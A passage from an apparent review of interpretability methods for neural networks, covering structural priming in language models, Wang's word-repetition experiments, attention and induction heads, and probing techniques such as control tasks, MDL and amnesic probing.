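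Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020), in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, extended the method to a wider range of constructions with gaps. They found evidence that the networks have a general representation of a gap's existence, but no evidence that the networks had learned any of the tested grammatical constraints that these constructions share.

### The same test on simpler models

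A test for syntax should find none in a model that doesn't represent syntax. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, tested two such models as controls on Prasad and colleagues' sentences.

One was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short sequences, here of up to four words. It cannot represent a clause inside another clause, yet it showed a larger effect for the same structure than for different structures in six of the seven cases. One of those six differences was not statistically significant. The model also reproduced part of the hierarchy, with the same order as in the LSTMs but much smaller differences. The effect was 0.610 when exposure and test matched in both passivity and reduction, 0.594 for passivity alone, 0.575 for reduction alone and 0.572 for neither. Short sequences can produce this order because,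 for example, "that the" is common in unreduced object relatives and absent from unreduced subject relatives.

For the other control, Kodner and Gupta gave the original study's trained LSTMs the exposure sentences with their words in random order, but left the test sentences intact. The effect was again larger for the same structure in six of the seven cases. Scrambling destroys the syntax but keeps the words, including those that can indicate the structure, such as "by". The templates that kept the sentences plausible also gave sentences of the same type similar vocabulary.

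These controls show that a network can pass the test without syntax, but not that the LSTMs lack it. Prasad and colleagues had asked only whether one effect was larger than another, without saying how large a difference would require syntax. The original LSTMs did have larger effects than either control, and each control missed part of the pattern. The n-gram model separated relatives from coordination only after exposure to coordination, while the scrambled sentences did so only after exposure to relatives. Kodner and Gupta suggest that word order and vocabulary together could account for the LSTMs' larger effects, but they did not build a model that combines the two. The results still support a weaker version of the original claim, that the LSTMs respond more strongly than the controls to something that distinguishes the structures. Kodner and Gupta suggest using grammatical nonsense as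 a stricter test, since it would weaken the link between structure and vocabulary.

### Putting the prime in the context

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, cite Kodner and Gupta's result among the reasons for doubting that language models encode structure. Their own experiment avoids several of the problems. They left the weights alone, put the prime in the text before the target, and measured

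log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | mismatched prime).

For the target "The professor sent the tea to the band", the matching prime might be "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and the mismatched one "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". The two primes have the same nouns and verb, so similarity in vocabulary can't favour either prime. In the main set of transfer sentences, prime and target share no words, not even a determiner or preposition, and the researchers used data on word associations to exclude related nouns and verbs. The measure also removes the need for a regression, because both of its terms concern the same target. Sinclair and colleagues object to the regression because it assumes a straight-line relationship with constant scatter, and they found neither in their own data.

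The PRIME-LM corpus has about 1.3 million pairs of sentences and covers active and passive sentences as well as prepositional and double objects. Of the several transformers tested on it, GPT2-large was studied most closely. It gave the target a higher probability after a prime with the same structure than after one with the alternative structure for 60.5 per cent of active targets, 81.0 per cent of passives, 65.4 per cent of prepositional objects and 72.1 per cent of double objects. Not every model was primed in both directions. In a small dialogue model, a passive prime raised the probability of active targets more than an active prime did. This is a general effect of passive primes, and it would have looked like priming if only passive targets had been tested.

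The researchers then varied the sentences given to GPT2-large:

- **Word overlap.** Repeating words from the prime in the target greatly increased priming. A repeated verb had more effect than repeated nouns, and for active and double-object targets, repeated function words had the largest effect of all. In people, function words matter little.
- **Implausible primes.** After nonsense such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", priming became negative for active and prepositional-object targets. It shrank but stayed positive for the other two.
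- **Distance.** Priming weakened as short filler sentences such as "you might come" separated the prime from the target. The drop was much steeper for transfer sentences than for actives and passives.
- **Repetition.** Priming grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five.
- **Longer noun phrases.** Priming survived, though often weakened, when one sentence had a phrase such as "the awful tea from Spain" where the other had a simple noun. A match between strings of word classes can't fully explain that.

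The test with implausible primes is close to the one Kodner and Gupta proposed, and GPT2-large passes it for only one structure of each pair. People, by contrast, show similar priming from nonsense and ordinary sentences. In the repetition experiment, Sinclair and colleagues compared up to five matching primes with a single mismatched one, so some of the growth in priming could come from having more text in the same simple style. Five mismatched primes would be a fairer comparison.

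### Scoring whole sentences or critical words

Both measures so far combine the scores for all the words in a sentence, which can hide where the change occurs. Suppose exposure lowers the surprisal of "that" in "The cake that the boy ate won a prize" by 0.9 and affects no other word. The average over the nine words falls by 0.1. It would fall by the same amount if the model had only adapted to short, simple sentences and every word had become 0.1 less surprising, but only the change at "that" would be evidence about relative clauses.

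Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, found another problem with whole-sentence scores. The targets "The baker gave the cake to the lady" and "The baker gave the lady the cake" share their first four words. If a double-object prime makes "The baker gave the" more likely, the measure counts this as a positive priming effect for the double object and a negative one for the prepositional object. By construction, the shared words contribute equal and opposite amounts to the two effects, regardless of how the model represents structure.

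For example, suppose the shared opening scores 0.8 higher after a double-object prime, and the rest of each target scores 0.3 higher after a matching prime. The priming effect is then 0.3 for both structures if only the words after the opening are scored, from the fifth word on. Scoring the whole sentence gives 1.1 for the double object and −0.5 for the prepositional object, which looks like a strong bias.

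When Jumelet and colleagues scored the whole sentence, only 26 to 38 per cent of items showed positive priming in both directions in the large models they tested. In Llama-2-chat, the correlation between the priming effects for the two structures was −0.76. Scoring only from the fifth word weakened the correlation to −0.52, so the shared opening had produced only part of the apparent bias.

Scores for single words also changed the interpretation of word overlap. When the prime and target shared nouns, the extra priming appeared only at the repeated nouns, which became more predictable. When they shared a verb, the later nouns also became more predictable, as if the model predicted a person after "gave the" in one structure and a thing in the other. A whole-sentence score rises in both cases, but only the effect of the verb suggests that overlap strengthens the representation of structure.

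### Priming in generated sentences

Another readout is the structure a model produces when it completes a sentence freely. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven models a prime followed by an opening such as "The student sent the". They used a trained classifier to label each completion as a prepositional object, a double object or neither. In all seven models, a prime led to more completions with its own structure than did no prime, a prime that didn't describe a transfer, or a prime with the opposite structure. The effect was generally stronger when the opening reused a noun from the prime.

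Which structure was easier to prime depended on how the increase was measured. The rate of prepositional objects rose by more percentage points, while the rate of double objects rose more relative to its baseline. For example, a rise from 20 to 30 per cent is larger in percentage points than a rise from 4 to 8 per cent, but smaller relative to the baseline.

The classifier's errors make this comparison harder. In hand-checked samples from three models, 28 to 50 per cent of the completions it labelled as prepositional objects were something else, compared with 6 to 17 per cent of those it labelled as double objects. If the false labels are about equally common with and without a prime, they raise the baseline and make the proportional increase for prepositional objects look smaller than it is.

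Xiao, Bennie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Cognition*, compare syntax trees instead of using fixed categories. They gave models that process both images and text a prime to read and then a picture to describe. They compared the syntax tree of the description with the trees of the prime and of a paraphrase with a different structure. They too found priming, though errors in the software that produces the trees would affect the result in the same way as classifier errors.

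### A graded series of primes

None of these experiments distinguishes a norm code from an exemplar code, because A(Y|X) measures how similar two structures are to each other. A model could represent relative clauses by how they differ from an average sentence or by how similar they are to stored sentences, and either code could produce the same hierarchy.

Jumelet and colleagues found that more surprising primes have larger effects, much as a norm code predicts larger aftereffects from more extreme faces. But any learner that corrects its predictions in proportion to its errors will also change more after a surprising sentence, whether or not it has a norm.

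An experimenter would need primes that vary in steps along one feature to tell the codes apart. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, come closest, with 22 verbs that differ in how strongly they favour one transfer structure over the other. They computed an average vector from Llama-2-13B's activity at the verb after a series of primes, then added it to the model's activity on a new sentence with no prime. Vectors from the middle and later layers reproduced priming. They then found a direction in these vectors that carries the verb's preference. Reversing every verb's value along this direction reversed the relationship between preference and priming, and giving all the verbs the same extreme value nearly abolished it. But the vectors did not reproduce the larger effect of surprising primes.

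This experiment uses graded primes but measures a preference between two structures. That readout has the same weakness as a two-answer judgement of facial gender. A suitable feature would have many values that the model can predict, such as the number of words in a noun phrase.

Suppose the average phrase has 3 words, but a model expects 2 after one verb and 8 after another. It then reads sentences whose noun phrases all have *a* words, with other verbs. Let *x* be the number it expected before exposure. Three rules for the change in that expectation are:

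- **Moving the norm.** The model stores each verb's value as a deviation from a shared norm, which moves a tenth of the way to *a*. Every expectation changes by 0.1(*a* − 3).
- **Strengthening exemplars.** Exposure strengthens evenly spaced units near *a*, with a tuning width of 2. The change is the formula for local repulsion with its sign reversed, here 0.1(*a* − *x*) exp(−(*a* − *x*)²/16).
- **Correcting errors.** Each expectation moves a tenth of the way to *a*, a change of 0.1(*a* − *x*).

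| Words in primes | Expected before exposure | Moving the norm | Strengthening exemplars | Correcting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | +0.09 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.2 | +0.17 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 8 | +0.2 | −0.17 | −0.3 |
| 11 | 2 | +0.8 | +0.01 | +0.9 |
| 11 | 8 | +0.8 | +0.17 | +0.3 |

Five-word primes distinguish a moving norm, which raises both expectations, from exemplars and error correction, which draw both towards 5. Distinguishing exemplars from error correction requires eleven-word primes, because only the influence of exemplars fades with distance. Broad tuning would make the three rules harder to tell apart, as it does for faces. Evenly spaced exemplars would then behave like error correction, and exemplars clustered around the average would behave like a moving norm.

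Every set of primes would also have to contain the same total amount of text, since longer phrases otherwise mean more exposure. The readout should be the probability that the phrase ends after each word, because a score averaged over the whole sentence would also reflect how predictable the extra words are.

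## Repeating a word in the prompt and reading at two positions

Structural priming experiments avoid repeating words where they can. Wang instead repeats one noun up to 30 times and measures its probability at one of two positions, shown here by a blank after three copies of "river":

- adjacent: "river river river ___"
- displaced: "river river river. The word I keep thinking about is ___"

The probability at the adjacent position rises with the number of copies and levels off by about 20 copies. The probability at the displaced position usually peaks early and then falls.

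### Thirteen models and five frames

Wang tested the displaced position on 13 models. Eleven are causal models, which predict the next word from the words before it. The other two, ModernBERT-base and ModernBERT-large, are masked models, which fill in a blank using the text on both sides. Wang tested each model on 182 to 258 nouns that are single tokens in its vocabulary, with 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 30 copies of the noun. The other four sentence frames were "The topic was", "I want to mention", "Let me tell you about" and "The most important thing is".

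The table gives results for six of the models with the first frame. The average fall compares the peak of the curve averaged over nouns with that curve's value at 30 copies. Wang's main statistic, the drop, uses each noun's own peak instead. It is the average over nouns of (peak − *P*₃₀)/peak, where *P*₃₀ is the noun's probability after 30 copies.

| Model | Copies at peak | Probability at peak | Probability at 30 | Average fall | Drop |
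|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 0.109 | 0.040 | 63% | 43% |
| ModernBERT-base | 3 | 0.668 | 0.372 | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 | 21% | 46% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 15% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0% | 14% |

Only ModernBERT-base, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B were also tested at the adjacent position. The other ten models, including Qwen2.5-14B, have no adjacent curve to compare with the displaced one.

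### A drop that cannot be negative

Wang reports a positive drop in all 13 models, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 30 copies is itself one of the candidates for the peak, so the drop is zero for a noun that peaks at 30 copies and positive for every other noun. A noun whose probability goes 0.10, 0.15, 0.19, 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 has a drop of 5 per cent, although the curve climbs and levels off.

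The confidence intervals don't solve this. Wang computed them by drawing nouns at random with replacement, 500 times, and averaging the drop in each draw. If only 4 of 200 nouns had a positive drop, fewer than 2 per cent of the draws would include none of those four, so the interval would still exclude zero.

For example, SmolLM2-1.7B's average curve was highest at 30 copies, yet its drop was 14 per cent. Another example comes from a test in which the prompt stated the noun as an answer, gave the block of copies, and then asked for the answer again. ModernBERT-large's average probability rose from 0.622 with 1 copy to 0.740 with 30, but Wang still counts it among the three models, out of four, in which the decline persisted, because its drop was 6 per cent.

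The size of the drop is more informative than its sign. Small fluctuations on a plateau could produce the 0.1 per cent drop in BERT-tiny, a two-layer model, but not the 73 per cent drop in Qwen2.5-14B. Phi-3.5-mini's 52 per cent drop is harder to interpret because its average probability never exceeded about 0.001.

### Average curves and shorter blocks

The average curves are better evidence because they don't have to peak before 30 copies. With the first frame, 12 of 13 did. But a flat curve with random wobbles would peak at one of the first five values five times out of six, so about 11 of 13 flat curves would also peak before 30 copies. The size of the fall therefore matters here too. OLMo-2-1B's curve barely fell after its peak, whereas ModernBERT-base's fell by 44 to 72 per cent in all five frames.

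The result also depends on the frame. In at least 15 of the 65 combinations of model and frame, the average curve was highest at 30 copies. Qwen2.5-7B's curve rose and then fell only with "The word I keep thinking about is", so even among the three models with an adjacent curve, the curve does not always rise at one position and fall at the other.

Wang also sorted 16,230 curves for single nouns by shape. The most common shape, at 55 per cent, was a rise to a peak at 10 copies or fewer followed by a clear fall, with the probability at 30 copies more than 30 per cent below the peak. Another 32 per cent of the curves roughly levelled off, and 7 per cent kept rising.

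The experiment was repeated with four multilingual models in Spanish, Chinese, German and French, using 28 to 49 nouns per model and language. All 42 combinations of model, language and frame had a positive drop, but the way the statistic is defined makes this nearly certain. In 30 of the 42 combinations, the average curve peaked before 30 copies, but this happened in only two of the nine combinations for XLM-R-large.

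A regression over all 13 English-language models puts the peak at 17.4 copies. It fits a parabola to the logarithm of the probability, and a parabola always has a turning point. For example, the curve 1 − exp(−*N*/5) rises and levels off without ever falling, but a parabola fitted to it at the same six numbers of copies would peak at 22.

If extra copies lower the probability, shortening the block should raise it again. In the four models Wang tested, cutting the block from 30 copies to the number at which each model's average probability peaked raised that average by 0.016 to 0.141. But these gains are differences between points on curves Wang had already measured, and the peak is by definition the highest point, so the average could not have gone down. Wang acknowledges that this is a closer reading of the same data rather than a new experiment.

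Cutting every block to 3 copies avoids choosing the peak after seeing the results, but its effects were mixed. The probability rose by 0.059 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.034 in ModernBERT-large. It rose by 0.015 in Qwen2.5-7B, with an interval that includes zero, and fell by 0.015 in OLMo-2-7B, whose curve peaks at 10 copies. It would be fairer to find each model's peak with half of the nouns and measure the fall with the other half.

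### Replacing the copies

Wang then replaced the 30 copies with other material. These are the average probabilities for Qwen2.5-1.5B with the first frame:

| Block | Target noun | Related words, total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of the noun | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| 3 copies of the noun | 0.121 | 0.005 |
| 30 related words | 0.012 | 0.154 |
| 30 random nouns | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 30 copies of "table" | 0.000 | 0.001 |
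| No block | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Wang concludes that exact repetition of the noun causes the effect, rather than prompt length or repetition in general. The controls show that the noun's probability rises much only when the noun is in the block. They provide little evidence about the later fall, because the last four blocks contain no copy of the noun, so its probability is already almost zero and a longer prompt could hardly reduce it.

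The experiment lacks a control with a block of 3 copies and 27 other nouns. If the target's probability stayed near 0.121 in that control, the extra copies would be responsible for the fall. If it dropped to about 0.06, the length of the block alone could explain the fall. Varying the position of the 3 copies would also show whether their distance from the blank matters.

Another control varied the wording of the frame. "The word I keep thinking about is" might invite a new word, so Wang compared frames that call for the repeated word, such as "That word again:", with frames that call for a different one, such as "Changing the subject, the new word is". Average curves peaked before 30 copies in 15 of 16 combinations of model and frame type. In OLMo-2-7B, the drop was much larger when the frame called for the repeated word (66 per cent) than when it called for a new one (28 per cent). In ModernBERT-large,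 it was smaller for the repeated word (13 per cent against 31). An expectation of a new word therefore can't explain the drop in general, though it may contribute in some models.

### More attention, lower probability

A transformer moves information between positions in the text through *attention*. Each position receives a weighted average of contributions from the positions it has access to, with weights that add up to 1. Each layer has several *attention heads*, each with its own set of weights.

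Wang measured last-layer attention from the displaced blank to the block of noun copies, averaged over heads and 10 nouns. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, going from 3 copies to 30 reduced the share per copy from 0.054 to 0.016 but increased the block's total share from 0.109 to 0.471. Despite this increase, the noun's probability had fallen.

A position's share of attention is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all positions in the prompt, so adding copies with the same score takes attention from everything else and raises the block's total. Wang treats this growth as a finding that needs explaining, because the total would stay the same if the copies divided a fixed amount of attention, but the amount is fixed only for the whole prompt. The totals that Wang reports equal the share per copy times *N* − 1, so the measurement apparently leaves out one copy. Going from 2 counted copies to 29,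 with all scores unchanged, would raise the block's share in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.109 to about 0.64, which is more than the observed increase. In ModernBERT-large, the masked model, the same calculation gives a rise from 0.089 to 0.59, but the total reached only 0.143. This nearly flat total is the more surprising result.

A head can give a noun a large share of its attention and still make that noun less likely. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes such heads in sentences where the correct continuation is a name other than the repeated one. In a model with 160 million parameters, one head gave 0.93 of its attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name, and its output lowered that name's *logit*, the score that the model converts into a probability. Similar heads might contribute to Wang's displaced decline, but nobody has tested this.

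Some of the attention may also have little to do with the noun. Language models often give the first token of a text far more attention than its content warrants, a pattern called an *attention sink*. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated tokens can attract similar amounts of attention in the middle layers. The first token can attend only to itself. In a prompt that opens with "river river river", each later copy averages contributions from identical tokens, so the first attention layer gives it nearly the same result as the first token. Later layers may then process it as if it were the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's *value* vector, the contribution that other positions receive from it, is unusually short. If long blocks of copies become sinks, the blank could attend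 to them more but receive less information from them. Wang names sinks as one possible mechanism, but the attention measurements cannot test it.

### How models copy

The best-understood mechanism of repetition is the *induction head*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains with the sequence ABCAB. An earlier head records at C that B came before it. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head uses this record to attend to C and makes C more likely as the next token. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, but it still depends on matching an earlier sequence.

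This would explain the adjacent curve in causal models. At the last "river", an induction head finds earlier positions that follow "river", and all of them contain "river". The displaced blank follows "is", which occurs nowhere else in the prompt, so the same search finds nothing. The rise at that position must come from another way of retrieving the noun. But when Wang's prompt states the answer before the block, the final "is" matches an earlier "is" that was followed by the noun. In that test, OLMo-2-7B's average probability rose from 0.270 to 0.622, as induction would predict, though the experiment did not isolate the heads responsible. The surrounding sentence can also matter. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that induction heads in Llama-2-7b attended to a repeated item in the sentences of interest but not in control sentences.

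Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked instead at individual units in the layers between attention operations. From each of four models, they collected 1,000 texts in which the model had started to repeat itself, and compared each unit's average activation over the 30 tokens before and after the repetition began. A few units became much more active, mostly in the last layer, with a second group in the middle layers. In Gemma-2B, the activity of the top four units kept growing as the repetition continued.

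Switching off the repetition neurons removed up to 25 per cent of the repetitions in new texts, or 35 per cent with the best settings, and was more effective than switching off random units. Adding 1 to their activations caused repetition in texts that had none. In one typical case, the model finished its sentence and then copied text from before the intervention, which suggests that the units encourage copying from the context rather than immediate repetition of a token. Activating random units also produced many repetitions, so some of the repetition may come from disturbing the model.

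Hiraoka and Inui selected these units by averaging over texts that repeat different phrases, so a rise in the units' activity indicates that something is repeating, not that the model represents "river" more strongly. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar directions of activity in the middle and final layers of three models, and activating them also increased repetition.

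Copying circuits don't account for all repetition. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that two distinct mechanisms sustain repetition in parallel. When the prompt consists of repeated sequences, models rely on a small set of attention heads that specialise during training. Loops that start after ordinary text have no such dedicated heads, appear earlier in training, and involve attention to words that carry little information. The outputs can look alike. Wang's block resembles the first case, but a displaced frame adds a new sentence, and it isn't known which mechanism applies there.

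The adjacent curve's plateau has a more general explanation. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, studied prompts with a question, an assertion repeated *N* times and a fixed ending. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the activity at the ending approaches a limit as *N* grows. The reason is that attention takes an average. If the copies contribute *v* each with weight *q*, and the rest of the prompt contributes an average of *u* with total weight *W*, the result is

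(*Nqv* + *Wu*)/(*Nq* + *W*),

which approaches *v* instead of growing without bound. The full proof also allows for the effect of distance on the weights and carries the argument through every layer. It covers causal models that encode position by rotating vectors, and assumes an unlimited context.

The limit depends on the question, so even endless repetition changes only some answers. In 80 to 86 per cent of cases with 1,000 repetitions, averaged over six models, an estimate of the limit correctly predicted whether the model's preferred answer would change. Repetition therefore doesn't work like accumulating evidence, which would eventually overcome any initial preference. The theorem is compatible with both of Wang's curves, because a quantity can rise and fall before it settles.

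### The same copies, read in two ways

It would be natural to interpret the adjacent curve as a representation of "river" growing stronger, and the displaced curve as that representation becoming fatigued. In a causal model neither can be right as a statement about the copies, because later words cannot affect earlier ones. With 30 copies of "river", the activity at every copy is exactly the same whether the prompt stops there or continues with a new sentence. Only what the model computes from that activity differs. (In a masked model the frame can also change the activity at the copies, so this argument does not apply.)

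A word's probability also depends on the logits of the other words, so it can fall even when the word's own logit rises. Suppose the target's exp(logit) is 1 and the rest of the vocabulary adds up to 7, which gives the target a probability of 0.125. If repetition doubles the target's value to 2 but quadruples the rest to 28, the probability falls to 0.067, about as far as it fell in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In that model, the target's average rank went from 7 with 3 copies to 75 with 30, but related words did not take its place, since their total probability was only 0.003. Recording the logits of the target and its competitors separately would show whether the target's logit fell or the competitors' logits rose.

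Wang calls falling curves "satiation-like", after the way a word seems to lose its meaning when people keep repeating it. Wang does not claim that models have the same mechanism. These models have no counterpart to the suppression state in the adapted AlexNet.

Neither curve identifies a norm or exemplar code. Exemplar units near "river" could produce a rise if exposure strengthened them or a fall if it weakened them. A norm that moved towards "river" could make the noun more expected or less distinctive, depending on the readout. The block of related words comes closest to a test of similarity, because the noun was not in the prompt and its probability still rose from almost 0 to 0.012. That rise could reflect overlap with stored cases, a shifted norm or a change of topic. The probability of related words as a group rose much more, but this may be copying, since the words in the block came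 from the same set.

As with structural priming, distinguishing the codes would require a feature with graded values. For example, an experimenter could repeat "warm" and measure whether the model then assigns higher or lower temperatures to other things.

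## What trained probes and interventions add

Wang measured repetition only at the output, through word probabilities. A trained probe reads the activity of a single layer, so it can detect a feature that the output doesn't reveal. It can also detect a feature that the rest of the network doesn't use. To check, an experimenter has to change the layer's activity and see what happens to the output.

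### Training a linear probe

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether one layer of a face-recognition network carries information about smiling. The experimenter runs labelled photographs through the frozen network, records the layer's activations *h* for each one, and adjusts the weights *w* and bias *b* of a separate classifier so that

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

is close to 1 for smiling faces and close to 0 for the others. The probe's score is its accuracy on photographs that played no part in the fitting.

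A score of 95 per cent shows that a weighted sum of this layer's activations can predict whether a person is smiling, when the weights are fitted to this set of photographs. It doesn't show that any single unit responds to smiling, or that later layers compute a similar sum. A low score doesn't show that the information is missing, because another kind of decoder might find it.

The standard example of a feature that a linear probe cannot compute is exclusive or (XOR). Let *h*₁ be 1 when a person's left eyebrow is raised and *h*₂ be 1 when the right one is. An expression is lopsided if exactly one eyebrow is raised, which is the XOR of *h*₁ and *h*₂.

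| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Lopsided | *u* = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂) | *v* = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1) | *u* − 2*v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To get all four cases right, a linear probe would need *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* to be positive, so their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, would also be positive. But it would also need *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* to be negative, and these have the same sum. No weights meet all these conditions, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. A probe with two rectified units of its own, *u* and *v*, gets all four right from the same activations.

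The training set can reverse a linear probe's result. If nobody in the training photographs raises the right eyebrow, a face in them is lopsided exactly when *h*₁ is 1. A linear probe then scores 100 per cent on similar photographs but misclassifies every face with a raised right eyebrow. The result also depends on the layer. If the network's next layer contains *u* and *v*, a linear probe succeeds there, although that layer has no information that the previous one lacked.

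Experimenters who probe many layers have many chances to find an effect. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides stimuli from 30 psychological findings and software that attaches small decoders to the layers of frozen vision networks. To test the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones, a decoder learns to estimate the circle's size from scrambled displays and then estimates the size in the real illusion. The main results, for 15 networks and nine of the findings, include only the layer with the largest effect in each network. Biscione and colleagues warn that results often varied widely between layers, and that some of the similarities to human vision broke down under closer analysis. If a network had 20 layers with no real effect and independent noise, the largest of the 20 estimates would average almost two standard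 errors above zero. Choosing the layer with half of the images and measuring the effect with the other half would avoid this bias.

### Allowing for what the probe itself can learn

The more powerful a probe is, the less informative a high score is about the layer. The activity of a feedforward network depends only on the picture, so any information a layer contains about a face is already in the picture. A large enough probe could therefore detect smiling, or a lopsided expression, from the pixels alone.

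In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured this capacity by giving the probe a second task with meaningless answers, called a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which tag goes with each word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, if a linear probe scores 90 per cent on real tags and 60 per cent on random ones, its selectivity is 30 points. A larger probe that scores 92 and 88 per cent would have a selectivity of only 4 points, so its slightly higher accuracy would be much weaker evidence of how the layer encodes grammar.

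Measuring selectivity can change which layer seems to encode a feature best. In ELMo, an early language model, Hewitt and Liang found that probes on one layer were slightly more accurate at tagging, while probes on the layer above were much more selective. The lower layer is closer to the words themselves, which makes memorisation easier. The control task corrects for this by giving words random labels, but it will not reveal other shortcuts that the real labels might allow.

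In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed a different correction in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They measured how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, the sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, which is few if the probe confidently predicted that label and many if it confidently predicted another.

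The table gives invented costs for 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two layers. Without a probe, each label costs 1 bit.

| Labels | Cost with layer A | Cost with layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 40 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 60 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 380 | 510 |

By the last block the two probes predict equally well, so their final accuracy could be identical. The total description length is lower for layer A because its probe needed fewer examples. A large probe that must memorise examples to score well also predicts poorly in the early blocks, which raises its total. Voita and Titov reported that description length was more informative and more stable than accuracy. It still depends on the kind of probe and on the order and choice of examples. It also measures how easily a probe can extract the feature, which may differ from how easily the network's next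 layer does.

### Features that the task did not need

Even a suitably simple probe can find features that the network does not use. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50 to classify one of these features while the other two varied independently of it. They then fitted linear probes for all three features to the frozen upper layers.

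Much of the information was present before training. Probes could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet with random weights, and could decode shape and texture at above-chance accuracy. In another set of pictures, small copies of one letter formed a large letter. Probes on the same untrained layer identified either letter with more than 60 per cent accuracy, when chance was 4.3 per cent. An experimenter who compared a trained network only with chance could mistake this information for something the network had learned.

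Training made the feature the task needed more decodable, unless decoding accuracy was already at the ceiling. The other two features became less decodable than in the untrained network, especially in later layers, but stayed above chance. So training partly suppressed the features the task didn't need. Similarly, the gender boundary that Vinken and colleagues found shows that AlexNet's activations separate male from female faces, but AlexNet may never use that difference to name objects.

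Training can also make a feature less decodable even when it predicts the correct answer. When colour and shape both predicted the answer perfectly in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, colour was much more decodable after training, and shape was sometimes less decodable than it had been with random weights. Networks also favoured shape over texture. These preferences matched how well probes could decode the features from the untrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on strings of 32 binary digits, with a linear feature in 16 of the digits and an XOR feature in the other 16. In some cases, networks suppressed a harder feature in favour of an easier one that predicted the answer less reliably.

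### Erasing a feature

*Amnesic Probing*, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, tests whether a network uses a feature by deleting it. The experimenter fits a linear probe, scales its weights *w* to length 1 and replaces each activation vector *h* with

*h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*,

which removes everything along the probe's direction. Other directions may still carry the feature, so the experimenter fits a new probe and repeats the step until no linear probe does better than chance. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activity. Deleting the same number of random directions shows how much of the change in output comes from the loss of any information at all. In the language model BERT, Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could decode a property did not predict how much deleting it changed the model's predictions.

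If deleting a feature doesn't change the output, the network may still have used it. Linear deletion cannot remove a lopsided expression from *h*₁ and *h*₂, because no linear probe detects it there. Later parts of a network can also compensate for a missing signal, as McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023).

If deleting a direction does change the output, the cause may be something else that the deletion removed. Suppose that age lies along the direction (1, 0) and grey hair along (0.8, 0.6). Deleting the age direction reduces a one-unit grey-hair signal from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), so a readout along the grey-hair direction falls from 1 to 0.36. An output that depended only on grey hair would then appear to depend on age. The deletion may also produce activity unlike any that occurred in training, in which case the network's response is weak evidence of how it normally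 works.

Reversing a feature's value does less damage than deleting it. In 2021, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues moved BERT's activity across the boundary of a linear probe for whether a word lies inside a relative clause. This changed BERT's predictions of singular and plural verbs in a way consistent with English grammar. In Prasad's earlier priming experiments, networks that grouped relative clauses more closely were no better at subject-verb agreement. The 2021 intervention gives more direct evidence because it changes the supposed representation and measures agreement in the same model.

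### Swapping activations

An experimenter can also copy activity from another input instead of constructing it. For example, the experimenter runs the network on a smiling face and copies part of the resulting activity into its run on a neutral face. If the output changes as it would for a smile, the copied part seems to carry information about the smile that affects the output. Each part of the combined activity comes from a real picture, although the combination may not occur for any picture.

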